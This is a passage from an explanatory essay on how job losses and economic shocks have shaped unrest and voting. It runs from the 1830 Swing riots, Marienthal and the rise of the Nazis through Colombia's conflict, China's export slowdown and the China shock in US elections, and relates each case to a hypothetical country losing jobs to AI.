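A parish could also riot because its neighbours had. *The Social Dynamics of Collective Action*, by Toke Aidt, Gabriel Leon and Max Satchell, tests whether a parish became more likely to riot after hearing of a riot nearby. The test was possible because news travelled slowly in 1830, reaching some places days before others.

Contagion multiplied the effect of local social and economic conditions by an estimated 2.65. For every 100 riots that local conditions alone would have produced, the spread of unrest produced another 165. Local sources of information mattered more than national ones, and local organisers helped the riots spread. The spread did not seem to result only from people learning whether the authorities were punishing rioters.

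A village with no threshing machine might riot because a village five miles away had one, and comparing the two would then understate the machine's effect. Such contagion may also explain part of the gap between the estimates above. Soil of one type often covers a whole district, so the soil comparison includes some of the riots that spread within the district.

In a country with television and phones, news of a riot reaches everyone at once. This might spread unrest further, or people might react less to distant news than they did to word from the next village. The figure of 2.65 comes from 1830, so we can't use it to tell which would happen.

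### Punishment and the later use of machines

The government put down the riots with troops and special courts. The courts passed 252 death sentences, but the government carried out only 19. It transported nearly 500 people to Australia and imprisoned several hundred more.

The rioters may still have got some of what they wanted. Many farmers raised wages or put their machines away, at least for a time. Hobsbawm and George Rudé, in their 1969 history *Captain Swing*, judged the Swing riots the most effective machine-breaking movement of the nineteenth century.

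Caprettini and Voth once made a bolder claim, reporting in the abstract of their January 2017 working paper that technology adoption and the rate of patenting slowed for decades in areas with riots. In a 2018 policy brief, they added that farmers there also avoided other new machines, and that patenting was higher in parishes farther from the violence, a pattern absent before 1830. If that were right, a short burst of unrest could hold back a region's economy for a generation.

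The claim does not appear in the abstract or main text of the 2020 article. Caprettini and Voth had already dropped it by the December 2019 version, although that version still lists "factor prices and technological change" among its keywords. They give no reason in either version. Space may have played a part, since the American Economic Association's *Call For Papers* sets a limit of 6,000 words and five tables or figures, and the article uses all five. But the appendix runs to more than forty pages and has no results on innovation either. Caprettini and Voth had also changed their method since the 2018 brief, which predicts the spread of machines from modelled wheat yields and water power, while the article uses heavy soil. The innovation results may not have held up under the new method, but that is a guess.

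A more basic problem is that comparing patents by distance from the riots could pick up the growth of Manchester and Leeds rather than an effect of the riots. The riots clustered in the south and east, so the parishes furthest from them were often in the industrial north, where invention was speeding up anyway.

### Reform under the threat of revolution

The Duke of Wellington's government, which opposed any change to the electoral system, fell in November 1830 while the riots were still spreading. Earl Grey's Whigs replaced it and proposed to abolish many tiny constituencies and give more people the vote. Their first bill survived a Commons vote in March 1831 by 302 to 301, and an election that spring gave reformers a large majority. The House of Lords rejected a second bill in October, which set off riots in Bristol and Nottingham. The Reform Act became law in June 1832 and raised the electorate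 from about 500,000 to 800,000.

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson offer a general explanation for such reforms in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000). In their model, a rich elite holds power, and the poor can overthrow it only at moments when they are well organised or the state is weak. The elite can offer money at such a moment, but the poor know it will have no reason to keep paying once the danger has passed. Giving them the vote is more credible, because it is hard to take back and lets them vote for transfers every year.

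A simplified version shows the logic. Let T be the most that the elite can transfer in a year and q the chance that the threat is present in any later year. Let δ be the weight people put on next year compared with this one. If the elite pays only when threatened, its offer is worth:

**T + q × T × δ ÷ (1 − δ)**

With δ at 0.9, that equals T × (1 + 9q). Suppose a revolution would be worth 6T to the poor after subtracting the cost of the destruction.

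| Offer | Value to the poor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers, threat in 1 year out of 10 | 1.9T | Revolution |
| Transfers, threat in 8 years out of 10 | 8.2T | Peace without the vote |
| The vote, with transfers every year | 10T | Peace |

An elite is more likely to concede democracy when the threat of revolt is rare than when it is constant. If the poor are always dangerous, the elite will have to keep redistributing income, so its promise to do so is credible and it can keep its monopoly of power. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why imperial Germany, with its strong socialist movement, built a welfare state before it became fully democratic.

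In *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), Aidt and Raphaël Franck counted the Swing riots within ten kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies and compared the counts with the results of the 1831 election. Constituencies with more riots nearby elected a larger share of reformers. The roughly 344,000 voters were mostly better off than the rioters, so Aidt and Franck conclude that seeing the violence at first hand persuaded voters that reform was the safer course.

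The result supports the model's first step, that fear makes people with power more willing to share it. But shopkeepers and farmers in distressed districts had their own complaints about taxes, tithes and the government, and might have voted for reform out of anger or sympathy rather than fear.

The model's second step fits this case badly because it assumes that the people who threaten revolution are the ones who get the vote. The Swing rioters had mostly asked for higher wages and an end to threshing machines, and their riots seem to have strengthened the position of other people with different demands. The Act of 1832 gave the vote mainly to middle-class men, and farm labourers had to wait until 1884. In 1834, the reformed Parliament made poor relief harsher.

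In the imagined country that loses 5 per cent of its jobs to AI, the displaced workers can already vote, so a government that feared unrest could not make its promises believable by giving them the vote and would need another way. A one-off payment would have the same weakness as the elite's money in the model. A legal right to support would be harder to withdraw, but only while enough other voters were willing to defend it.

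## Mass unemployment, protest and the fall of democracies since 1900

Job loss alone cannot explain the different political outcomes of past labour-market shocks. The farm labourers who rioted in 1830 had lost part of their winter work. A century later, almost everyone in an Austrian factory village lost their job, and the village became quieter. Germany suffered the same slump, and its democracy collapsed.

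### Marienthal, the village that did not revolt

Marienthal had 1,486 people and one large employer, a textile factory that closed in stages between July 1929 and February 1930. Two years later only one family in five had anyone in regular work. About three-quarters of families lived on unemployment payments, and a typical income was a quarter of the old wage.

At the time, Austrian socialists were arguing about whether long unemployment made workers revolutionary or apathetic. Otto Bauer, who led the Social Democrats, suggested that a group of young researchers in Vienna study the question in Marienthal. Their study became a classic of social science, but Clavey (2019) argues that later readers have largely overlooked its political origins.

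In *Marienthal* (1933), Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel set out to combine statistics with close knowledge of daily life. Their colleague Lotte Danziger lived in the village for about six weeks from December 1931, and others kept visiting until May. The team opened a file on each of the 478 households, recorded 62 life histories and asked 80 people to write down how they spent a day. Partly to win people's trust, they also handed out some 200 pieces of clothing, ran a free medical clinic and taught dressmaking and gymnastics. Because the researchers held a wide range of political views, nearly every organisation in the village let one of them in.

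The village's own records show how far public life had shrunk:

| Activity | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Loans from the workers' library | 1929 to 1931 | −49% |
| Subscriptions to the main socialist newspaper | 1927 to 1930 | −60% |
| Membership of the Social Democratic Party | 1927 to 1931 | −33% |
| Membership of the German nationalist athletic club | 1927 to 1931 | −52% |
| Membership of the socialist cremation society | 1927 to 1931 | +19% |

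Cost doesn't explain the decline, because the library had stopped charging, the newspaper offered the unemployed a cheap rate, and the clubs had cut their fees to almost nothing. The cremation society grew because a small subscription saved a family from a ruinous funeral bill.

Vote shares hardly changed between 1929 and 1932. The Social Democrats went from 80 to 79 per cent, while the Communists and other small parties together rose from 3 to 6 per cent. Turnout stayed above 90 per cent, but voting was compulsory. Fist fights after political meetings had once been common, but in the 1932 campaign only a few posters were destroyed.

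Some people turned their hostility on neighbours instead. In 1928 and 1929 the authorities received nine anonymous letters accusing villagers of working while drawing relief. In the next two years they received 28, of which 21 were unfounded. People also helped each other, and local officials thought the balance between kindness and spite had not changed much.

After visiting about a hundred families, the researchers described the most common attitude as resignation. Resigned families kept the house clean and looked after the children, but they had no plans and had stopped expecting anything. A smaller group remained "unbroken" and kept looking for work. Others had fallen into despair or apathy. One man had sent 130 job applications in a year without getting a reply, and now spent half the day in bed to save on breakfast and heating. Unbroken families had about 34 schillings a month for each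 adult or equivalent, against 19 to 25 for families in despair or apathy. This suggests that small differences in income mattered a good deal, although apathetic people may also have been worse at getting what help there was.

Marienthal fitted Joachim Voth's conditions for organised resistance well. Its people had lost their jobs at the same time, in the same place and from the same employer. They also had a history of militancy. It took cavalry to end a strike in 1890, and the whole workforce joined the national textile strike of 1925. But those strikes had stopped machines that an owner wanted to run. By 1932 demolition workers had pulled down much of the factory, so there was nothing left to stop and nobody nearby who could give the jobs back. Some of the livelier people had also left, which can weaken protest even when most people stay. The theatre club had lost several of its better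 actors, and the researchers attributed the small shifts in the vote mostly to emigration.

This evidence comes from one village, which the researchers chose because nearly everyone there was out of work. They noted that Germany looked quite different. Lazarsfeld later admitted that they had never stated their sampling procedures and had sorted families into types by intuition. Still, the membership figures and election results don't depend on intuition, and they are consistent with withdrawal.

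People who have given up on politics are unlikely to overthrow a constitution, but they may not do much to defend one. Political withdrawal did not protect Austrian democracy. In March 1933 the chancellor, Engelbert Dollfuss, stopped parliament from meeting and began to rule by decree. Some Social Democrats took up arms in February 1934 and lost within days.

### Who voted for the Nazis

German unemployment rose from 1.4 million in 1928 to 5.6 million in 1932. Over roughly the same period, the Nazi Party's share of the vote rose from under 3 per cent to 37 per cent, though most of the unemployed did not vote for the party.

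Nobody can look up how unemployed people voted, because the ballot was secret and there were no reliable opinion polls. Researchers know only how many unemployed people lived in each district and how many votes each party got there. Inferring individual behaviour from such totals is called ecological inference, and it easily goes wrong. If districts with many unemployed people also had many Nazi votes, those votes may have come from worried neighbours who still had jobs.

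District totals do limit how each group could have voted. Suppose a district has 1,000 voters, of whom 500 are self-employed, and the Nazis get 600 votes. Even if all 500 of the other voters chose the Nazis, at least 100 of the self-employed must have done so too. Nazi support among the self-employed was therefore between 20 and 100 per cent. King, Rosen and colleagues (2008), in *Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler*, calculated such limits for 681 districts and used a statistical model to estimate the most likely figures within them. They did this separately for Protestant and Catholic areas with low, medium and high unemployment.

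Most groups moved towards the Nazis by about as much as the country did, which is what happens in nearly every large electoral swing. King and colleagues therefore concentrated on the groups that moved more or less than average. Two groups that the slump had hurt badly went in different directions:

- **Unemployed people** gave the Nazis less support than average. They turned more to the Communists, or in Protestant areas to the Social Democrats as well.
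- **The "working poor"** gave the Nazis much more support than average, at least in Protestant areas. King and colleagues use this term for shopkeepers, artisans, small farmers and other self-employed people, along with domestic workers and people who helped in a family business. Their incomes had collapsed, but few of them were likely to become unemployed.

King and colleagues attribute the split to what each party offered. The Communists promised to help the jobless and to take property into common ownership. A shopkeeper close to bankruptcy had no use for unemployment benefit and wanted to keep the shop. The Nazis defended private property, attacked big business and promised to revive the economy. From 1930 they also had a detailed programme for farmers.

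An estimated 44 per cent of Protestants voted Nazi, compared with 16 per cent of Catholics. The Catholic Centre Party had close ties to the Church and to local welfare schemes, and priests told people not to vote for Hitler. Catholic domestic workers, who were as poor as Protestant ones, mostly kept voting for the Centre. In most Catholic areas, shopkeepers and other self-employed people gave the Nazis more support than average, but in Catholic areas with high unemployment they unexpectedly backed the Social Democrats and the Centre. King and colleagues cannot explain that exception and say it may count against their theory.

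Estimates of how people changed their votes between 1930 and July 1932 are consistent with this. In Protestant areas, only 1 or 2 per cent of people who had voted Communist in 1930 switched to the Nazis, compared with about half of those who had not voted or had chosen a minor party.

The model has to estimate 30 numbers for each district from 11 known totals, so the details may be unreliable. It implies that more than 90 per cent of the self-employed in Protestant areas with high unemployment voted Nazi in July 1932, which is hard to believe of any large group in a free election. The occupational data also come from a single census in 1933. The direction of the results is more reliable than their size, and older research had also found that unemployed Germans leaned towards the Communists.

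This evidence suggests looking beyond the 1.5 million people who lose their jobs in the imagined country. Café owners, landlords and freelancers who depend on office workers' spending could lose much of their income without being counted as unemployed. In Germany, people in a similar position moved furthest to the right.

### Brüning's spending cuts

Heinrich Brüning, a Centre Party politician, became German chancellor in March 1930 and set out to balance the budget during the slump. He raised taxes, cut civil servants' pay and restricted unemployment benefits, mostly by emergency decree. He also thought that visible suffering would persuade other countries to drop their demand for First World War reparations. Between 1930 and 1932, national government spending fell 14 per cent after allowing for falling prices, and spending by the German states fell 8 per cent.

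In *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (2021), Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues test whether these measures helped Hitler. They use spending figures for 98 cities and tax figures for about a thousand districts, covering the four national elections from September 1930 to March 1933. In their basic comparison, they follow each city over time to see whether the Nazi vote rose more where spending fell more.

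A failing economy might have led a city to cut its budget and could also have changed how its residents voted. Galofré-Vilà and colleagues address this with a shift-share instrument. Suppose two cities each spend 100 marks a head, and one gets 40 of them from the national government while the other gets 10. If the national government cuts all transfers by a quarter, the first city loses 10 per cent of its budget and the second loses 2.5 per cent. The difference comes from how the cities were funded in 1929, before austerity began. A city's dependence on transfers had no significant link to its religion, unemployment or house-building.

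Across the tests, one standard deviation more austerity (roughly the gap between a typical place and one with noticeably harsher measures) went with a Nazi vote a quarter to half a standard deviation higher. The estimate for spending was only about 15 per cent larger with the instrument than in the ordinary comparison. Tax rises had a similar effect. The pattern also held across 1,080 pairs of neighbouring districts on opposite sides of a state border, where economic conditions were alike but budgets differed.

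Cuts to health and welfare had the largest effect on the Nazi vote. In the 51 cities with detailed death records, the Nazi vote also rose more where mortality rose. When Galofré-Vilà and colleagues controlled for mortality, the estimated effect of health cuts shrank by about a third and was no longer statistically significant. They take this as a sign that austerity raised the Nazi vote partly by making people suffer. Poverty could also have raised mortality in other ways, so this part of the evidence is only suggestive.

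By contrast, local unemployment had no significant link to the Nazi vote in most of the tests on cities. This agrees with King and colleagues, as does the finding that tax rises increased Nazi support more in rural districts and in places with many self-employed people.

The timing supports a link between austerity and the Nazi vote less clearly. Brüning issued the first austerity decree in July 1930, and the Nazis jumped to 18 per cent that September, when the cuts had had very little time to hurt many people. Galofré-Vilà and colleagues regard the result as an early rejection of the policy, which the Nazis had campaigned against, but much of the rise must have had other causes. The second half of 1932 fits better. Austerity eased, and the Nazi vote fell from 37 to 33 per cent in November, although the economy was also starting to improve.

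The study compares places, so it gives good reason to think that harsher cuts produced more Nazi votes, but it cannot show how many of the 37 points Brüning was responsible for. Jacopo Ponticelli and Voth have studied the wider link between budget cuts and unrest across Europe, so that link does not depend on this one case.

The July result did not put Hitler in office, and his party was losing votes when President Hindenburg appointed him chancellor on 30 January 1933. The party never won a majority in a free election, and even that March, in an election marked by violence and intimidation, it won only 44 per cent. The slump and the cuts made the Nazis the largest party, but a small group of conservatives around the president chose to give them power, believing they could control them. Bartels's argument that democracies erode from the top fits this last step well, though Hitler would have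 had little to bargain with if he had not had the votes.

### The rest of the interwar world

People often generalise from Germany, so it helps to know how typical it was. *Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s* (de Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke, 2013) collects results from 171 elections in 28 countries between the wars. It covers anti-system parties, which wanted to replace the system of government and not just the people running it. The figures here are for the fascist and other extreme-right parties among them.

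| Country | Vote at last election before the slump (%) | Highest vote afterwards (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2.6 | 43.2 |
| Romania | 1.2 | 25.1 |
| Hungary | 3.8 | 22.8 |
| Belgium | 0 | 18.6 |
| Austria | 0 | 9.2 |
| Netherlands | 0 | 4.2 |
| Sweden | 0 | 0.7 |
| United Kingdom | 0 | 0 |
| United States | 0 | 0 |

The German figure includes a conservative nationalist party that had moved to the extreme right by 1932. The British figure is zero partly because the main fascist party did not stand in the 1935 election. Even so, the results varied widely between countries. In the median country, the extreme right's vote share rose from zero to 1.8 per cent. The United States had a depression about as severe as Germany's, but its voters elected Franklin Roosevelt.

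Democratic history and the outcome of the First World War account for much of the variation in extreme-right gains after 1929. Excluding Germany, the extreme-right vote rose by about 1.4 points in countries that had been democracies before 1914, and by about 6 points in the others. It rose by 2.5 points in countries that had won the war or stayed neutral, and by about 8 in countries that had lost it. Extreme-right parties could still gain votes in countries with a long democratic tradition, such as Belgium, which had held parliamentary elections since 1831. Religious and ethnic divisions, which feature in many accounts of the period, made no consistent difference.

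The economy mattered too, but the effect came from growth over the previous three years or more, and one bad year had no reliable effect. De Bromhead and colleagues estimate that a collapse like Germany's between 1928 and 1932 would add 4.7 points to the extreme-right vote in an average country, and 7.8 points in one without a democratic past. The actual German increase was about 40 points, or 19 if two nationalist parties are counted as extreme throughout. Even on the larger estimate, economic decline therefore explains only roughly a fifth to two-fifths of the German rise. The rest must come from factors that growth rates do not capture, such as Brüning's choices, the weakness of the older parties and the Nazis' skill as campaigners.

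The slump did not help Communist parties in the same way. De Bromhead and colleagues found no link between growth and the Communist vote, which they think was partly because of the parties' strategy. In 1928 the Communist International, the Moscow-based body that directed these parties, ordered them to treat social democrats as their main enemy, which ruled out alliances on the left. Meanwhile, fascists were promising that the state would do something about the economy.

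This study measures output, not jobs. The two fell together in the 1930s, so the difference hardly mattered then. In the imagined country, however, output grows throughout, so a formula based on growth would predict fewer extremist votes, if anything. Either job loss during a boom is politically much safer than the 1930s were, or extremist voting depends on something that usually moves with output, like insecurity or lost income, rather than on output itself. We can't tell which from the interwar elections, because none took place during a boom with mass job loss.

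Votes for extremists are also a poor guide to which democracies fell. By this count, Italy's fascists won 1.6 per cent of the vote in 1921, and Mussolini became prime minister the next year. Poland's democracy fell to an army coup in 1926 and Yugoslavia's to its king in January 1929, though neither country had a measurable extreme-right vote. All three cases came before the Depression. De Bromhead and colleagues quote the political scientist Nancy Bermeo, who concluded that economic failures are "not consistently powerful predictors" of democracy's decline.

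### Wages, spoils and the decision to fight

Economists have a simple theory of why poverty might cause violence. Anyone who joins an armed group gives up the wages that ordinary work would have paid, and those lost wages are the opportunity cost of fighting. In rough form, a person joins if:

**share of the spoils − risk of death or prison > wages from ordinary work**

A fall in wages makes fighting more attractive, and so does a rise in the value of what there is to steal. The theory therefore predicts that violence will be caused by bad economic news in some places and by good news in others.

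Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas tested this in Colombia, where left-wing guerrillas, right-wing paramilitaries and the army had been fighting for decades. Their 2013 article *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict* covers almost a thousand municipalities from 1988 to 2005. Coffee takes a lot of labour to grow, so its price largely determines what rural workers can earn. Oil employs few people but produces a lot of revenue. World prices for both changed sharply, for reasons that had little to do with any particular Colombian town.

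The price of coffee fell by about two-thirds between 1997 and 2003. This led to an estimated 18 per cent more guerrilla attacks and 31 per cent more paramilitary attacks in the average coffee-growing municipality than in places without coffee. Wages and working hours also fell in the coffee-growing municipalities, as the theory requires. The price of oil more than doubled between 1998 and 2005, and paramilitary attacks rose by about 14 per cent in the average oil-producing municipality. Wages do not explain that increase. Oil royalties had increased local budgets, and armed groups kidnapped more politicians and community leaders to get the money.

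AI could in principle both lower what displaced people can earn and raise the profits of a few companies. Lower earnings make people easier to recruit, but there must be an armed group for them to join. Colombia had several that were already recruiting in areas the state barely controlled. In Marienthal, people would have given up almost no wages by fighting, but nobody fought because there was no group to fight for and nothing to seize.

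China shows what happens when workers have no vote and the state is strong. Its exports slowed sharply between 2013 and 2015, and Filipe Campante, Davin Chor and Bingjing Li study the effects in *The Political Economy Consequences of China's Export Slowdown* (2023). They measure exposure much as the China-shock studies do, but use the export mix of each prefecture, an administrative area usually centred on a city.

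Prefectures with a worse slowdown had significantly more strikes. Chinese workers in those years often struck over unpaid wages or severance pay, so unlike the people of Marienthal, they were confronting an employer who owed them money and might still pay. Local governments responded by spending more on public security and social programmes, and their annual reports put more emphasis on keeping order. The central government was more likely to replace the local party secretary where there were more strikes than the fall in exports would predict. It seems to have tolerated some unrest as the normal result of a bad economy and blamed local leaders only for the excess.

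None of this threatened the regime. A fall in demand for labour led to protest, which a government with plenty of money and police contained. Strikes are also a modest form of unrest, and the authorities may have stopped other kinds before they began. The Chinese evidence shows more clearly that displaced workers protest when they have a claim to press than how far such protest could go against a weaker state.

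### After the financial crisis of 2008

The Great Recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis was the largest test of rich democracies since the 1930s. *Mass Politics in Tough Times* (2014), edited by Bermeo and Bartels, examines how citizens in Europe and North America reacted. In most countries they reacted mildly. Voters punished governments, as they usually do in a recession, but did not abandon their basic political views or take to the streets in large numbers. Where the reaction was dramatic, people were often protesting against their government's response to the crisis, especially austerity, more than against the crisis itself.

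*Going to Extremes* (2016), by Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch, covers more than 800 elections in 20 rich countries between 1870 and 2014. In the five years after a financial crisis, the vote for far-right parties rose by about 30 per cent on average. Parliaments became more fragmented, government majorities shrank, and strikes, riots and demonstrations became more common. Ordinary recessions and severe slumps in which the banking system survived had no comparable effect.

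These findings conflict less than they appear to. A 30 per cent rise takes a party from 10 per cent of the vote to 13, which most people would still call a mild reaction. Bermeo and Bartels's contributors were also writing soon after the crisis, when many countries had held only one election since it began. Funke and colleagues found that most of the political effects faded within ten years, which matches the temporary polarisation that Mian, Sufi and Trebbi had reported.

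The difference between financial crises and other slumps is harder to explain. If only unemployment mattered, a deep recession should be just as dangerous with or without a bank failure. Financial crises may be more dangerous because they look like somebody's fault, particularly when governments rescue the banks and then cut spending, or because they leave people in debt for years. The averages cannot separate these explanations. It is also unclear which kind of slump AI would resemble, since companies would have displaced people on purpose but nothing would have failed.

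Greece and Spain had the highest unemployment, above 25 per cent in 2013. In Greece, the neo-Nazi party Golden Dawn rose from 0.3 per cent of the vote in 2009 to 7 per cent in May 2012, and the radical left later came to power. Spain had mass demonstrations and a new left-wing party, but no radical-right party won seats in its parliament during the crisis. Both countries had been dictatorships until the mid-1970s, yet both remained democracies. Unemployment on the scale of the early 1930s is evidently not enough to bring down a modern European democracy, at least one with pensions, unemployment insurance and membership of the European Union.

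### What separated the violent cases from the quiet ones

Unrest was most likely where people could gain something from it. The farmers of 1830 could raise wages and put away their machines, Chinese employers could pay what they owed, and Colombian armed groups could pay recruits. The people of Marienthal had no similar prospect of gain, and they did not protest despite their desperation. How much people have lost is therefore a weak predictor of unrest unless they can also pressure someone into concessions or seize something of value.

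Large electoral swings depended more on how far the economic damage spread beyond the unemployed. The Nazis grew by winning over shopkeepers, farmers and people who had not voted before. They grew more where government cuts had deepened the hardship, and their programme appealed to people with property to lose. Spain had at least as many unemployed people relative to its population, but it had no comparable party to benefit.

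Democracies broke down when people who already held power, such as a president, a king or an army, chose to abandon the constitution, which was usually young or associated with defeat in war. A slump could make that choice easier by discrediting the moderate parties, but it did not force it. In Italy, Poland and Yugoslavia, democracy broke down before the slump began.

This account of democratic breakdown rests on very few cases. Roughly a dozen European democracies fell between the wars, several of them before 1929. Those that fell afterwards had been through the same world war and the same depression, and their leaders watched and copied one another, so the cases are not independent. There are also more plausible causes than countries to test them on. Germany was the only one with a large industrial economy, mass unemployment and free elections until its democracy fell, and it differed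 from its neighbours in many other ways.

On this record, a long-established democracy with 7 per cent unemployment and a growing economy would be unlikely to suffer a constitutional collapse. But none of the democracies that fell in the 1930s was losing jobs because of rising productivity, so the record contains no close match for a country that loses jobs to AI while its economy grows.

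## How import competition and robots have changed votes

The China shock is a closer match for the imagined country than the interwar slump, because the American economy mostly grew while factory towns lost jobs. Most people who lost work could also vote. In the United States and western Europe, import competition and robots seem to have typically moved votes by a percentage point or two, more often to the right than to the left. Which party gained also depended on what the parties were offering.

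### Matching factory towns to congressional districts

Autor and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence. They measure the shock in commuting zones, which are groups of neighbouring counties that form one labour market.

Their instrument, Chinese exports to eight other rich countries, works only if Chinese exporters succeeded in roughly the same industries there as in the United States, and they did. Imports from China rose in at least 343 of 397 manufacturing industries in each of the eight countries, and the pattern across industries resembled the American one, with correlations from 0.55 for Switzerland to 0.96 for Australia. The most likely common cause is that Chinese factories became more productive, helped by market reforms that sped up after China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001.

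US House districts often cut across commuting zones, so Autor and colleagues divide the mainland into 3,772 pieces, each the overlap of one county with one district. Rowan County in North Carolina, for example, was split among three districts. Each part gets the exposure of the county's commuting zone, Charlotte, and the election results of its own district. They weight each piece by its share of its district's voting-age population, so all 432 districts count equally.

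Redrawn boundaries were a further problem. After the 2010 census, 425 of the 432 districts changed shape, and redrawn districts switched party about four times as often as the others. Much of this switching did not come from voters changing their minds. Autor and colleagues therefore leave out any two-year period in which a district changed shape, and add up the political changes before and after it.

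They also control for each area's share of manufacturing jobs, its region, its residents' age, race and education, and its vote in earlier presidential elections.

### Television, donations and Congress

The table compares a place at the 75th percentile of exposure with one at the 25th. Each figure is the extra change in the more exposed place.

| Outcome | Period | Extra change |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News's share of the cable news audience | 2004–2012 | +5.2 points |
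| Campaign donations from liberal donors | 2002–2010 | +35% |
| Campaign donations from moderate donors | 2002–2010 | +12% (not significant) |
| Campaign donations from conservative donors | 2002–2010 | +23% |
| Turnout in elections to the House | 2002–2010 | +2.6 points |
| Republican share of the House vote | 2002–2010 | −0.5 points (not significant) |
| Chance of electing a Republican to the House | 2002–2010 | +11.8 points |
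| Chance of electing a conservative Republican | 2002–2016 | +13.2 points |
| Republican share of the presidential vote | 2000–2016 | +1.0 point |

The television figures come from meters and diaries in about 100,000 households. Fox News openly supports Republicans, so its ratings are a rough guide to how many people want conservative news. People in exposed areas switched from MSNBC and CNN to Fox but did not watch more cable news overall. About four-fifths of the switch had happened by 2008.

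Autor and colleagues score donors from liberal to conservative by the candidates they support. Donors who back the same candidates as the National Rifle Association count as conservative, and those who back the same candidates as the big public-sector unions count as liberal. In 2002 the liberal, middle and conservative thirds of the scale each supplied a third of the money. Donations in exposed districts then grew at both ends of the scale and changed little in the middle.

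In House elections, Republicans became more likely to win without gaining votes overall. A party can do this if it gains votes in close races and loses them where it was going to win or lose anyway. In exposed areas, the Republican vote share seems to have risen in competitive districts and fallen in those safe for either party, although none of these separate estimates is statistically significant. Republicans also won more often by narrow margins and less often by landslides.

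The timing is also odd, because exposure made no difference to which party won a seat up to 2008, although most of the growth in imports was over by then. The Republican gains appeared in 2010, when the Tea Party, a movement of hard-line conservatives, brought many new members into Congress. A financial crisis, the election of a Democratic president and the rise of the Tea Party all came between the job losses and these gains, and any of them may have been needed to turn local decline into Republican seats.

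The new Republicans were mostly conservatives, meaning that, judging by who donated to them, they belonged in the less centrist half of the party as it stood in 2002. Moderate Democrats lost the most, and their falling chances of election account for about 86 per cent of the conservative gain by 2016.

Autor and colleagues call their evidence "strong though not definitive", which seems fair, since several of the main results are close to the threshold for statistical significance. The effect on electing a Republican is twice its standard error, about the minimum for significance at the 5 per cent level, and the effects on conservative donations, conservative Republicans and presidential votes fall slightly short of that. The margins of error may also be too small, as in other shift-share studies. The evidence is strong mainly because very different measures, from television meters to official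 donor lists, point in similar directions. Autor and colleagues add that only later elections can show whether the shift lasts.

### Majority-white and majority-minority areas

The same shock had opposite effects in different places. Autor and colleagues split counties by whether non-Hispanic white people made up most of the voting-age population in 2000. Both groups had the same average exposure.

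In majority-white counties, exposure to import competition raised the chance of electing a conservative Republican. In other counties, it raised the chance of electing a liberal Democrat by 21.5 percentage points and lowered the chance of electing a moderate Democrat by 21.1 points. Because liberal Democrats replaced moderate ones there, the balance between the parties hardly changed. Republicans gained seats overall because far more districts have a white majority.

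Donations follow a similar pattern. In majority-minority areas, only liberal donors gave significantly more, while in majority-white areas both liberal and conservative donors did. Autor and colleagues warn that splitting the data this way raises the risk of chance findings, and only 281 of the 3,772 pieces are majority-minority.

The election results also don't separate the votes of white and non-white residents of the same county, the same ecological inference problem that complicates work on the Nazi vote. The television data, however, record the race of each household's head. Between 2004 and 2016, exposure moved non-Hispanic white households towards Fox by two to three times as much as other households of the same age.

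Noland (2019), in *Protectionism under Trump*, concluded that exposure to trade moved American counties towards the Republican candidate in 2016, but that the effect depended on residents' race, diversity, education and age. Noland rejects the idea that support for protectionism was purely a response to globalisation.

Competition for public money and stronger group identity could both produce this split, as the second section explained. In a model by the economists Nicola Gennaioli and Guido Tabellini, voters can see politics as a conflict between classes or between cultures. If an economic shock makes the cultural conflict more prominent, people who lose from trade may want more protection from imports but less redistribution, even though redistribution would help them. A government that offered these voters larger benefits might then win back fewer of them than it expected.

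### The 2016 election with a smaller shock

Every county chooses between the same presidential candidates, so presidential votes are easier to compare than votes for Congress. Autor and colleagues use the elections of 2000, 2008 and 2016, in which no sitting president was running. From 2000 to 2008, a county at the 75th percentile of exposure to import competition moved about 0.9 percentage points further towards the Republicans than one at the 25th. From 2000 to 2016, the difference was about 1 point.

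The 2016 election was close enough that a one-point shift could matter. In *A Note on the Effect of Rising Trade Exposure on the 2016 Presidential Election*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2016) calculate that Hillary Clinton would have beaten Donald Trump if Chinese imports had grown half as much. They measure imports up to 2014 and estimate that each extra point of import penetration added 1.67 points to the Republican share. They then subtract part of that effect from every county and add up the votes again. The table gives Trump's lead in percentage points, with negative numbers where Clinton would have led.

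| | Actual | Shock 10% smaller | Shock 25% smaller | Shock 50% smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.27 | −0.08 | −0.61 | −1.49 |
| Wisconsin | 0.81 | 0.37 | −0.28 | −1.38 |
| Pennsylvania | 1.24 | 0.89 | 0.37 | −0.50 |
| Trump's electoral votes (270 needed) | 306 | 290 | 280 | 260 |

These figures use an early count that put Trump about 73,000 votes ahead in Pennsylvania. His final lead was about 44,000. By the same arithmetic, the final count implies that Clinton would have won if the shock had been only a quarter smaller.

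However, the estimate of 1.67 has a margin of error from about 0.3 to 3.0. At the bottom of that range, Trump would have won even if the shock had been half as large. The calculation also has the missing intercept problem, because it scales up a comparison between counties.

Autor and colleagues call their scenario "extremely restrictive" because it assumes that imports changed only the two candidates' vote shares. Without the China shock, Republicans might have nominated someone else, and Congress would have had different members in the years before the election.

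### When exposed areas moved towards the Democrats

Viewed over a longer period, the same kind of shock seems to have helped the left at first. *Did trade liberalization with China influence US elections?* (Che, Lu and colleagues, 2022) found that areas more exposed to Chinese competition moved towards the Democrats after 2000, compared with the 1990s, but that this gain later faded.

Their measure of exposure comes from a change in the law. The United States has a low set of tariffs for WTO members, averaging 4 per cent, and a high set dating from 1930, averaging 34 per cent. From 1980 presidents gave China the low rates one year at a time, and after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 there was a real chance each year that Congress would refuse to renew them. This made it risky to build a Chinese factory to supply American customers. In October 2000 Congress passed a law to make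 the low rates permanent, and imports from China surged.

Che and colleagues measure an industry's exposure by the gap between its two tariffs, which is the tariff increase that Chinese exporters no longer risked. For each county, they average these gaps, weighted by each industry's share of local jobs. Factory closures around 2000 cannot have caused the gaps, which mostly reflect decisions made seventy years earlier.

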